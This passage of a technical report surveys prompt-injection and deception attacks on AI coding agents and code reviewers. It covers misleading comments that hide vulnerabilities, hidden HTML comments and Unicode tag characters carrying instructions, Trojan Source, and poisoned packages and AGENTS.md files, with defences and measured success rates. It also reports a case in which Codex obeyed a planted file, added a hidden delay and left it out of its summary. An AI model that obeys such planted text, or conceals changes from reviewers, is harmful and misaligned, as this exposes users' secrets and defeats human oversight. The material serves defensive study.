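| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Thornton used McNemar's exact test, which looks only at samples where the result changed. For DeepSeek Chat, six results changed, five of them from a miss to a detection. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven in either direction would have a probability of

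2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 21.9%

Across three versions of the review prompt, Thornton counted 28 cases in which a commercial model missed a flaw only when the misleading comment was present. With the standard prompt, the models had 14 such misses, but they also found 13 flaws only when the comment was present. Thornton ran each test once, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru got a very different result with an attacker that adapted its comments. They tested four vulnerability detectors on 125 newly written C and C++ functions, each of which could crash a program by using a missing memory address. A second model read the detector's explanation of the flaw, wrote comments to counter it and revised them for up to five rounds. This hid 91.2% to 100% of the flaws each detector had previously found. A single fixed comment saying the address was valid hid only 2.6% to 17.3%.

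The comments that worked generally claimed that something outside the visible code made it safe, as the comment about the login module does. One detector, VulTrial, has several agents debate each finding, and the agent assigned to defend the code could cite the false comment as evidence. VulTrial's verdicts no longer included any of the 105 flaws it had found.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results seem to. Fixed comments had little effect in either study, and Thornton didn't test adaptive ones. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors also used older or smaller models, including GPT-4o, so a newer model might resist better. The adaptive attacker had up to 60 attempts at each flaw and needed only one to work. Some successes may be due to inconsistent verdicts, since VulTrial found 105 flaws in one run without comments and 98 in another.

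An attacker also needs to see the detector's explanations, which is easy if they can run the detector privately. A review bot that explains its findings on each pull request would supply the same information, though maintainers might notice dozens of revisions to one comment.

*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) reports a smaller test in which a false safety comment made the detector RepoAudit drop a real finding in one of three runs. It also describes comments that can suppress findings without persuading a model. Some scanners discard a finding when the code contains a particular marker, which maintainers use to silence false alarms. If a scanner accepts these markers from anyone, an outsider can suppress a finding by including one in a pull request.

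People have already tried to influence AI reviewers with comments. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts the company found in March 2026 on Workers, its service for running customers' code. The scripts set up proxy connections and contained thousands of repeated comments telling AI systems that the code was harmless.

Cloudflare then added similar comments to 100 known malicious or abusive scripts and tested seven unnamed models. On average, the models detected 67.3% of the original scripts. With the comments added, they detected 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file and 99% when comments made up more than a quarter, apparently because so many safety claims looked suspicious. File size may explain part of the drop to 53.3%, since a few comments take up a smaller share of a large file, and the models detected only 12% to 18% of scripts over 3 MB, with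 or without misleading comments.

### Getting an agent to act

In some products, comments have led an assistant to misuse its access. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes one such attack on Duo, GitLab's AI assistant. Duo read everything on the page a user was viewing, including source code, and could access the same private projects as that user. The researchers hid instructions in the source code of a public merge request. When a user asked an ordinary question about the file, Duo fetched code from the user's private project and put it in the web address of an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to the attacker's server.

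Legit Security reported the problem in February 2025 and published its account in May, after GitLab's fix. GitLab said it had dealt with both the prompt injection and the unsafe display of Duo's answers. The patch that Legit Security describes stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside sites. This blocks the leak even if Duo still follows a hidden instruction, but it wouldn't prevent a misleading answer.

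Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot that attackers could exploit by putting instructions in source files. Copilot could change project files, including the editor's settings, without the user's approval. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the official record, says that an attacker could run code on the developer's computer and rates the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10.

Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists Visual Studio 2022 as vulnerable from version 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) gives the exploitation status as "none", but that assessment seems to date from within a day of the flaw's publication, so it is weak evidence about later exploitation.

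READMEs suit this kind of attack because they normally contain commands to run, and an agent asked to install a project has good reason to follow the setup section. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) built a test set by adding malicious instructions to the setup or requirements sections of 500 real READMEs, 100 for each of five programming languages.

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how the user's request changes the risk. They put malicious code in test and configuration files from 20 real projects. The code tried to send a secret to an attacker's server. They then gave Codex with GPT-5.4 four kinds of task, with 480 runs of each.

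| Task | Runs in which the secret leaked |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Anyone who ran the tests, whether a person or an agent, would have run the malicious code, so the attack didn't depend on the agent believing a false statement. The rates therefore can't be applied to comments or READMEs, where the agent first has to decide to act on the text. They do show that the same poisoned project can be much more dangerous for one request than another. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn users more often but didn't significantly reduce the leaks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

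### Deleting comments before the model reads the code

Removing all comments before a model reads the code blocks any instruction or false claim that exists only in a comment. Cloudflare recommends this for screening scripts. A scanner only has to produce a verdict, so it can work on a stripped copy and leave the original unchanged.

Thornton found mixed results when misleading comments were stripped from code before models reviewed it. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 94.0% to 96.9% and GPT-5.2's from 91.9% to 95.9%, while DeepSeek Chat's fell from 93.0% to 89.0%. Thornton concludes that stripping hurts weaker models by removing useful context. The evidence for this is thin, because DeepSeek had also scored 89.0% on the original uncommented code, and the 4-point difference between that score and its score with misleading comments was not significant.

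Wu and Nita-Rotaru decided against deleting all comments because honest ones help detectors. They tested more selective defences, and the next table shows how often the attack still succeeded. The first three columns of figures give the share of previously detected flaws that the attacker could hide. The last column gives the share of the attacker's strongest comments that got past the defence, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

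| Detector | No defence | Told to distrust comments | Analysed without comments first | Unverifiable comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 97.4% | 93.9% | 49.6% | 2.5% |
| VulnLLM-R | 91.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Vul-RAG | 95.5% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 0.4% |
| VulTrial | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 0.6% |

Telling the detector to distrust comments often failed because the detector repeated a comment's claim in its own reasoning and then relied on it. Analysing the code without its comments first helped only if later steps didn't overturn the result, and VulTrial's debate usually did overturn it. In the last defence, a separate model removed any comment it couldn't verify from the visible code. It would probably remove the comment about the login module whether or not the comment was true. The tests of this filter used only comments written for the undefended detectors, so an attacker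 who adapted to the filter might do better.

Deleting comments and docstrings does more harm when an agent has to change the code. The agent loses the reasons for unusual decisions, and if it saves the stripped file, it deletes the project's documentation. Python programs can also read their own docstrings while running, for example to display help, so removing them can change a program's behaviour. Deletion doesn't help with a README, which is all documentation.

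Names and strings (pieces of text that the program uses) also remain. In the shop example, an attacker could delete the comment and make the same claim by renaming the variable to `checked_name`. Thornton cites CodeCrash, a study in which misleading comments, names and docstrings reduced models' performance on code reasoning by an average of 23.2%. Cloudflare recommends replacing variable names with neutral ones, but this also removes accurate clues about what the code does. Strings are harder to remove because the program may need them for error messages, web pages or database commands.

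Reviewers can also keep the comments and give the model better evidence. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* reports that Codex Security, OpenAI's vulnerability scanner, dismisses a finding only on evidence from the source. Thornton's most successful method was giving the models the results of static analysis, in which a conventional program looks for flaws without running the code. This raised detection to 96.9% and found 27 of 57 flaws that the models had missed. But Thornton had already confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in the benchmark, so the method would probably help less with flaws that static analysis misses.

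## Text that human reviewers do not see or do not check

In July 2026, someone filed an issue with Gemini CLI that looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys. Its source also contained a comment that GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer would have seen only the bug report, but an agent would have received the comment too. According to Nakibly and Babo, the writer claimed in the comment that the project's agent for finding duplicate issues was in a maintenance mode, and told it to copy the workflow's GitHub token to a place where a later step could leak it.

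People write issues, comments and READMEs in Markdown, which GitHub converts into a formatted page. People usually read the page, but most agents receive the Markdown source. Hidden text is anything in the source that the page doesn't normally show.

### Where each technique hides text

| Technique | Where it hides text | Where a person can still notice it | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | Formatted issues, comments and READMEs | The source, and code blocks | Notes in templates, data for bots |
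| Tag characters | Almost everywhere, including the source | Editors that highlight unusual characters | Some flag emoji |
| Zero-width characters | Almost everywhere, including the source | Editors that highlight unusual characters | Persian, Arabic and Indic scripts, combined emoji |
| Variation selectors | Almost everywhere, including the source | Editors that highlight unusual characters | Choosing an emoji's style |
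| Bidirectional controls | They reorder text on the screen | Tools that display the controls as symbols | Mixing Hebrew or Arabic with English |
| White LaTeX | Formatted pages with a white background | The source, or a dark background | Coloured formulas |
| CSS hiding | Package registries, documentation sites, editor previews | GitHub's website, and the source | Page layout |

An HTML comment is text between the markers `<!--` and `-->`. When a pull request changes a Markdown file, GitHub's default view shows the source, so a reviewer can see the comment, but the formatted page does not show it. HTML comments are by far the most common technique in Nakibly and Babo's data, probably because they are easy to write and projects already use them. Microsoft also found them in attempted attacks on public repositories whose workflows used agents from several vendors.

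The same technique worked against Copilot Chat, GitHub's question-and-answer assistant, which has the same permissions as the person using it. *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*, from eSecurity Planet, describes how the researcher Omer Mayraz could make the assistant leak code and secrets from private repositories by hiding instructions in a pull request's description. GitHub has since fixed the flaw.

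GitHub can display mathematical formulas written in LaTeX, which includes a command for setting the text colour. CSS, which controls a web page's appearance, can hide text or shrink it to nothing. GitHub's website removes such styling, so the text is visible there, but a package registry that displays the same README may hide it.

The remaining techniques use Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number called a code point. Some code points have no shape of their own but affect the characters around them, so even the source can look empty. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and format characters had no visible effect when tested in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Other programs may display some of those 130.

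Zero-width characters can hide a message in binary. One character stands for 0 and another for 1, and eight of them encode a letter, so a 12-character instruction needs 96 invisible characters. Variation selectors normally choose between versions of the preceding character, such as a black-and-white or coloured heart. Unicode has 256 of them, so each can represent a different byte value.

### Tag characters

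Tag characters offer the most direct encoding. They form a block of code points that mirrors ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. To convert a character, a program adds its ASCII code to U+E0000:

| Letter | ASCII code (hexadecimal) | Tag character |
|---|---|---|
| r | 72 | U+E0072 |
| u | 75 | U+E0075 |
| n | 6E | U+E006E |

The word "run" written in Unicode tag characters is three characters that almost no font displays. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that several leading models nevertheless process tag characters as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them.

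A model receives text as numbered tokens, and a tokenizer can produce these from invisible tag characters as well as from visible ones. The encoding preserves the spelling of each word because it shifts every letter's Unicode number by the same amount. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, the three tag characters for "run" share their first three bytes and differ only in the last. A model that has learned this pattern can recover the word, unless the provider removes the tag characters before the text reaches the model.

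### Tests on Jules, Amp and Windsurf

In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested tag characters on several coding agents and published the results on his blog, Embrace The Red. In one post, *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, a GitHub issue contained a visible request for a harmless code comment. It also contained instructions, written in tag characters, to add an extra function and to compile and test the program. Jules, Google's cloud coding agent, added the function and ran it.

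Jules produced a plan before starting, and the hidden request was visible in the plan's details. But Jules approved the plan automatically, so nobody had to read it. Rehberger also found that a user could start the attack just by giving the issue a "jules" label, which made Jules copy the issue's text, including the invisible characters.

Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* shows that invisible instructions could make Amp, an agent from Sourcegraph, leak a password-like key. The instructions made Amp search for the key, add it to a web address and request that address. Rehberger found that the attack was more reliable when the visible words "Do this now:" came before the invisible text.

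Rehberger tested Windsurf, an AI code editor, with a file that looked empty but contained hidden instructions. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the model, Windsurf followed the instructions and called its web tool. Windsurf's own SWE-1 model seemed to detect the invisible characters but couldn't yet interpret them, according to Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*.

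| Agent | Reported to the vendor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Jules | May 26, 2025 | Rehberger knew of no fix by mid-August |
| Amp | June 14, 2025 | Sourcegraph quickly fixed it, apparently by removing the characters from the input |
| Windsurf | May 30, 2025 | Windsurf acknowledged the report, then stopped replying; after Rehberger began publishing, it said it was working on fixes |

Rehberger had told Google about the underlying behavior of its Gemini models in February 2024. At the time of his tests, OpenAI was the only major model vendor he knew of that removed tag characters before they reached the model. Users of other models depended on each application to remove them.

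These were demonstrations, and Rehberger acknowledged that models didn't always follow the invisible text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often five somewhat newer models did, using trivia questions that contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer. The tests used either tag characters or zero-width characters, let the models run Python code in half of the conditions, and varied how much the system prompt revealed about the encoding. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer.

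| Model | Without Python | With Python | Tag characters | Zero-width characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 43.3% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Python helped because the models could write a short program to decode the message. But the high rates also depended on hints in the system prompt, which an outsider normally can't write. When there were no hints, the models complied between 0% and 11% of the time with Python and at most 1.1% of the time without it.

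Rehberger's attacks worked without such hints, perhaps because his visible text invited the agent to act, while Graves's trivia questions already had an obvious answer. Rehberger also needed each attack to work only once. Graves didn't test Gemini, the model family behind Jules, so his results don't show whether Google's models have improved.

GPT-5.2's near-zero result for tag characters fits Rehberger's report that OpenAI removes them. Graves suggests that tokenizer differences could explain the result. Either way, zero-width characters still reached GPT-5.2, so blocking one set of invisible characters leaves others available.

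### Trojan Source

The best-known earlier attack with invisible characters deceived people about what a compiler would do. Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source*, first released in 2021, used bidirectional controls, which are characters that tell a program to display text from right to left or left to right. Documents that mix, say, Hebrew and English need them. If a file contains "abc" between two suitable controls, the screen shows "cba".

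Compilers generally read characters in the order the file stores them, regardless of display order, and allow almost any character inside comments and strings. An attacker can therefore put bidirectional control characters there to change how the line is displayed, so that part of a comment looks like code or part of the code looks like a comment.

In one Python example, a bank account holds 100 and a function appears to subtract 50. The word `return` appears to be part of the function's docstring, but Python executes it, so the function exits before the subtraction and the account still holds 100. In a C example, a check for administrator rights appears to be active code but is inside a comment, so the program never performs it.

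Boucher and Anderson built working examples in 12 languages and reported the problem to 19 organisations, nine of which committed to a patch. The Rust compiler now rejects suspicious bidirectional control characters, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, warns about them. The Java team considered the problem one for code editors to solve. GitHub began warning about these characters in files (*Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, 2021), and Atlassian highlights them in Bitbucket and its other products.

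According to Kaspersky's *Invisible implants in source code*, the programmer Russ Cox argued that the attack wasn't new, that many editors would reveal it through syntax highlighting (which gives comments and code different colours), and that careful review made compiler patches unnecessary. Similar tricks had existed before, but Boucher and Anderson found that highlighting varied between editors and attacks, and an attacker could test the target's editor in advance.

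A language model receives characters in their stored order, as a compiler does, so a coding agent could notice a Trojan Source attack that a human reviewer misses. But a person can still be deceived when an agent asks them to approve a command. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that bidirectional controls can make the command on the screen differ from the one the person approves.

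### What reviewers can see but seldom examine

Reviewers can miss a change even when every character is visible. A contributor to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, once replaced an ordinary letter with a Unicode lookalike in a pull request. Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue* relays lead developer Daniel Stenberg's report that no reviewer or automated test noticed. Such a change in a web address could send users to a different site. The project now automatically checks all its files for unexpected characters.

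GitHub's warning about hidden Unicode didn't help, because the substitute letter was visible. Stenberg later updated his original post, *detecting malicious unicode* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), to say that GitHub was working on a fix.

Reviewers also miss flaws written in ordinary characters. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily better reviewers. But in *Less is More* (2022), an experiment with 150 developers, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability.

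Large changes are another problem. SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco and found that reviewers detected far more defects per line in changes of under 200 lines than in larger ones. Some large changes may contain fewer defects per line, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue. Changes at Google are usually much smaller. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reported a median of 24 changed lines across nine million reviewed changes.

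A single update to a lock file can change thousands of lines. GitHub folds many generated files in a pull request, including common lock files, and the reviewer has to click to open them. GitHub also delays loading very large changes. Folding saves time because people rarely learn much from reading generated files, but it affects only the web page. An agent that searches the working folder can find text in a folded file as easily as in any other.

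Trail of Bits relied on reviewers not checking lock files when it put the backdoor from its Copilot attack in one. Each entry in a lock file typically includes a package's version, its download address and a checksum, a short value computed from the package's contents. The checksum doesn't protect against a malicious edit to the lock file, because an attacker who changes the address can replace the checksum too. A conventional program can check these files more reliably than a tired reviewer, for example by rejecting any address outside the expected package registry.

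Template text gets little attention because it is the same in every pull request. A reviewer who has seen a project's checklist many times is unlikely to check the next one's source for an added sentence. Some projects also deliberately give people and agents different text. Nakibly and Babo describe a pull request to pandas-stubs, a Python project, that began with a detailed plan for an AI agent, labelled as invisible to human reviewers. The plan was harmless, but practices like this make hidden instructions seem normal.

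### The xz backdoor

Reviewers also tend to check less when they trust the contributor. In 2021, an account named Jia Tan began contributing useful patches to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, pressed the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and was publishing releases by 2023.

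In February 2024, Jia Tan added malicious code inside binary files that looked like test data. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files to test its decompressor, so reviewers had little reason to suspect unreadable data. The script that started extracting the code was in the release archives but not in the Git repository, so even someone who read every commit would have missed it.

On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the holder of a particular private key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 while investigating logins that took about half a second longer than usual. He reported on the oss-security mailing list that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 were affected. They had reached test releases of several Linux distributions, but most of the stable releases didn't include them.

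The attack didn't involve a coding agent, but it shows the limit of any defence that relies on a contributor's status, because Jia Tan had earned a trusted author's access. Requiring valid signatures wouldn't have helped either, since the attacker controlled the account.

### Warnings and filters

A warning leaves the text intact and lets a person decide what to do. GitHub (2025) added a warning about hidden characters in files, but the announcement doesn't mention issues or comments. Rehberger hid his instructions for Jules in an issue. In an automated workflow, there may also be nobody to read a warning before the agent starts.

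Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore warnings. On behalf of Boucher and Anderson, GitHub searched more than a billion commits for bidirectional controls that lacked a matching end marker. It found 7,444 commits, which led to 2,096 files still in public repositories. Of the results, 98.8% were false positives, many of them probably from tools that had inserted the controls incorrectly. The few relevant results included a test file for a security scanner and deliberately obscured JavaScript.

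**Filtering by format** removes hidden text whoever wrote it. GitHub tries to remove invisible Unicode and hidden HTML before passing text to its agents, so that they receive only what maintainers can see. GitHub's current documentation for Copilot's cloud agent gives HTML comments in issues and pull request comments as an example of what is filtered out. However, VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists a hidden HTML comment as the route for the April 2026 attack on Copilot, so the filter either missed that comment or was added after the attack. Anthropic's GitHub action also removes HTML comments and invisible characters, though Anthropic warns that attackers may find new ways around this.

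When Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks, no model complied once this kind of filter had removed the hidden comments. But the filter also removes a project's own hidden comments. In aidevops, a project for running AI agents, each agent posts a hidden comment to claim an issue, waits eight seconds and checks whether another agent claimed it first. Without those comments, two agents could start the same work. Other projects use hidden comments to tell an AI reviewer which language to write in or which blocks of text to skip.

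Removing all unusual Unicode damages ordinary writing. Persian uses a zero-width character between some parts of words, and many emoji use zero-width characters to combine several symbols. If an agent edits a file after a filter removes these characters, it may save the damaged version. Graves recommends removing characters in the Unicode tag block and suspicious sequences of zero-width characters while keeping normal uses.

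Another option is to make the characters visible instead of deleting them. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with a cleaned version, recording what the cleaning removed and displaying invisible characters as written codes. This helps a human reviewer, but an agent could still decode the message from the codes, as the models with Python did in Graves's tests.

**Filtering by author** removes only the text that outsiders have hidden. Nakibly and Babo recommend it because it keeps messages from the project's members and bots. But it makes mistakes when GitHub's author labels are wrong, such as for project leads with private membership and for text that bots repost.

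Template text also appears under an outsider's name, so a filter that checks only the account would remove any hidden instructions the project had put in the template for its own AI reviewer. Comparing the text with the project's templates first, as Nakibly and Babo did, would prevent this but takes more work than checking only the account.

Copilot's cloud agent combines the two approaches. GitHub filters out hidden text and also withholds all comments from people without write access, including fully visible ones. This blocks many attacks, but a maintainer has to repeat any useful details from those comments if the agent needs them.

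For approvals and other permissions, Nakibly and Babo recommend replacing hidden comments with visible labels or check results that only maintainers can set.

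## Dependencies, submodules and vendored code

Most software projects use code that other people wrote and continue to change. A coding agent may read that code, along with the comments, documentation and instruction files that come with it. A package's publisher can therefore put text in front of an agent without interacting with the project where the agent works, even if it is a private corporate project.

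A direct dependency is a package that the project itself lists. A transitive dependency is one that another dependency needs, so the package manager (the program that downloads packages) installs it too. Maintainers may never have heard of their transitive dependencies. ChainDrop, a self-spreading program that infected 444 JavaScript packages in August 2026, reached many projects this way. *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026) lists keyv, flat-cache and cache-manager, which few developers choose for themselves, among the infected packages.

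Outside code can also come in through a submodule, which points to a fixed commit in another repository, or as vendored code, which somebody has copied into the project.

| Type | Who can change it | When a change reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct dependency | The package's publisher | When someone installs the new version |
| Transitive dependency | The publisher of a package the project may not have chosen | When someone installs the new version, often while updating a different package |
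| Submodule | The other repository's maintainers write the text; this project's maintainers choose the commit | When the project moves the pointer and someone checks out the submodule |
| Vendored code | This project's maintainers, or an outsider whose change they merge | At the next checkout after the change |

An outsider's pull request can also add a dependency, point a submodule to a different commit or edit vendored code, and an agent that works on the unmerged branch gets those changes.

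### How an agent comes to read them

Package managers often install packages in a folder inside the project, such as `node_modules` for JavaScript. An agent that isn't sure which arguments a function takes can open the installed source there. This is good practice because the model may have learned an older version. But the agent also reads any comments and docstrings the publisher wrote.

A search of the whole project is more likely to find text in vendored code than in installed packages. Developers usually set Git to ignore the package folder, and ripgrep, a popular search program, skips ignored files unless the user or agent overrides that default. Vendored code is part of the repository, so its comments appear in the results beside the project's own.

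Some packages direct agents to their documentation. Next.js, a framework for building websites, includes its full documentation in the installed package. New projects get an AGENTS.md that tells agents to read the relevant guide before writing code. From version 16.3, the Next.js development server writes this instruction into AGENTS.md and keeps it up to date.

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* explains why the company, which develops Next.js, chose this approach. In its tests, agents completed every task when AGENTS.md contained an index of the documentation. They completed at most 79% with skills, which are instructions that an agent loads when it judges them relevant. Vercel was testing its own product, but the result gives maintainers a reason to let a package direct their agents. When they upgrade the package, they also replace the text that agents read first.

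### Instruction files inside packages

A package can contain its own AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The publisher may have included it by accident, since many projects keep such a file for their own contributors. Whether another project's agent loads it depends on how the harness treats instruction files in subfolders.

The following rules come from OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*, Cursor's *Rules*, GitLab's *AGENTS.md customization files*, and Anthropic's and GitHub's documentation.

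| Agent | When it uses an instruction file in a subfolder |
|---|---|
| Codex | Only if the subfolder lies on the path from the project's root to the folder where Codex is working |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md after Claude reads or edits another file in that subfolder; AGENTS.md in some cases |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md when a tool accesses a file or folder there |
| Cursor | AGENTS.md when the agent works with files in that folder or below it |
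| GitHub Copilot | The nearest AGENTS.md in the folder tree takes precedence |
| GitLab Duo Chat | AGENTS.md when a task requires working with files in that folder |

Codex is therefore unlikely to load a package's instruction file automatically unless somebody starts it inside the package. Claude Code and Gemini CLI could load one when they look up a function in the package. Anthropic and Google describe no exception for package folders, although they don't discuss this case directly. By default, Claude Code reads a subfolder's AGENTS.md only if the project has no CLAUDE.md in that subfolder, in the working folder or in any folder above the working folder.

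Harnesses do not always behave as documented. In October 2025, the Cursor user ezhsergei (2025) reported that only the main AGENTS.md loaded automatically, contrary to the documentation. Another user complained of the opposite in *Cursor loads all rules from all folders in monorepo*. Developers can check which files load more directly in Claude Code, which prints a line in the terminal when it loads an instruction file from a subfolder.

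### Code that runs and text that persuades

A malicious package can harm a project by running code when it is installed or imported. This is the ordinary supply-chain danger, and it doesn't require an agent. The package's text can also lead an agent that reads it to do something harmful, even if none of the package's code runs.

Defences against malicious instructions can miss malicious code. *LivePI* (2026), a test of agents' resistance to prompt injection, includes a repository whose malicious code runs on import. A filter that looks for malicious instructions doesn't detect this, because the attack doesn't need to instruct the model. NVIDIA's researchers saw a similar gap in Cursor. Its agent blocked an attempt to inject a command through an issue, but installed a malicious Python package from a pull request, and the package's code ran during installation.

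Scanners for malicious code can miss harmful advice in a package's documentation because they look for signs such as installation scripts, unexpected network connections and deliberately obscured code. Suppose the documentation advises programmers to turn off certificate checks, which confirm a server's identity, whenever a connection fails. The package contains no malicious code, so a scanner would report nothing. The flaw appears only when an agent follows the advice while writing code for another project.

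A scanner could search for text addressed to AI agents, but it would also flag Next.js, which contains such text. Ordinary wording can also be more effective than an obvious command. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file looked like a long set of engineering guidelines and included an instruction for Codex to install a malicious package from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. In Forever's tests, most of which replaced the malware with a harmless substitute, Codex ran the code more than 90% of the time, but it refused a short request to install a package.

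That case shows that plain text can lead an agent to install malicious code, but the file was in a downloads folder and nobody knew how it had got there, so it isn't evidence that packages carry such files. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) tests whether text in skills can have the same effect. An instruction to prefer the attacker's package often had moderate success, but human reviewers could often spot the unfamiliar name. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an attack that aims to substitute a malicious package whenever a task would normally call for a particular legitimate one.

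### NVIDIA's AGENTS.md attack

A package can also plant text by running code. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates this on the cloud version of Codex. The researchers wrote a small Go program that printed "Hello, World!" and used a library they had made malicious. They asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".

1. While Codex worked on the task, it built the program and the library's code ran.
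2. The library checked for an environment variable that Codex sets. Without that variable it behaved normally, so a developer testing it on an ordinary computer would have seen nothing wrong.
3. In Codex's container, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file in the project folder. The file claimed priority over the user and told the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program, ignore the requested change and keep quiet about the delay.
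4. Codex followed the file. It also added a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay.
5. The summary of the resulting pull request left the delay out.

According to OpenAI's current documentation, Codex loads instruction files once, at the start of a run, but the library wrote this file during the run. Codex may have found the file while working in the folder, or the 2025 version may have behaved differently. NVIDIA reports one demonstration and no success rate.

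NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025 and, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), published it on April 20, 2026. OpenAI decided in August 2025 not to make changes, reasoning that a malicious dependency can already run code and that the attack added no significant risk. NVIDIA called this assessment fair but argued that redirecting the agent adds a new kind of danger.

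OpenAI's argument is strong for this example. The library could have edited the program itself, and anyone who read the change would have seen the delay and the odd comment. The greeting also still read "Hello, World!", so the agent had visibly failed at its task. But instructions can do more than a fixed edit, because an agent can adapt a harmful change to code the attacker has never seen and write a plausible description of it. This matters most in changes too large for a reviewer to read closely.

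Turning off internet access didn't prevent the attack either. NVIDIA lists network limits among its mandatory controls because they stop an agent from sending data to arbitrary sites. Codex had no internet access in this test, but the harmful change still left the container in its pull request.

### Worms that target coding agents

Attackers have since released malicious packages that alter the settings of coding agents on developers' computers. Several are worms, which spread by themselves using stolen credentials. In February 2026, the security company Socket described a campaign it called SANDWORM_MODE, which used at least 19 npm packages. Some had names similar to Claude Code's, such as `claud-code`.

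The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) reports that the worm added a malicious MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf and other AI assistants. The server offered three tools that seemed harmless, but each contained instructions for the assistant to read private keys and password files and collect them in a local folder for later theft. The article describes what the worm was designed to do, not how often assistants followed the instructions.

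Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the worm also searched for Git repositories on the victim's computer, added a malicious package to the repositories' project files and pushed the change from the victim's account. To a colleague, a maintainer would have appeared to add the new dependency.

Other packages changed agent settings in ways that run code without persuading a model:

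| Case | What it changed | Did the model have to follow text? |
|---|---|---|
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Added an MCP server with hidden instructions | Yes, for the attack on AI assistants |
| SAP-related packages, April 2026 | Added startup commands to Claude Code and VS Code, and changed workflow files | No |
| AsyncAPI packages, July 2026 | Rewrote settings for Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and VS Code | No |

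Blake Crosley's *AI Agent Config Security Is Supply Chain Security* (2026) says that the startup commands in the SAP case could keep working after a developer removed the package. The AsyncAPI malware came from a worm framework called Miasma. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that Miasma put the same malicious program into seven kinds of configuration file for package managers, agents and editors.

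Package checks can miss such changes, according to the security company Tenable, because they inspect the installation script, scan the package and verify its checksum on the assumption that the harmful part stays inside the package. With these worms, it ends up in the agent's configuration. Flagging every package that edits an agent's files would catch the worms but also flag Next.js, so somebody would still have to read what changed.

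### From an upstream release to a downstream agent

Update bots such as Dependabot can quote commit messages as well as release notes from the upstream project, the one that publishes the package.

Suppose the Python library with the crashing date parser uses a small package for reading calendars. Text could travel from that package to the library's agent as follows:

1. A stranger fixes a bug in the calendar package. The title of the pull request describes the fix and adds that automated reviewers can approve the update without checking it.
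2. The package's maintainer looks at the code, finds it correct and merges it without editing the title.
3. The maintainer publishes a new version. GitHub can generate release notes from the titles of merged pull requests, so the stranger's sentence appears in them.
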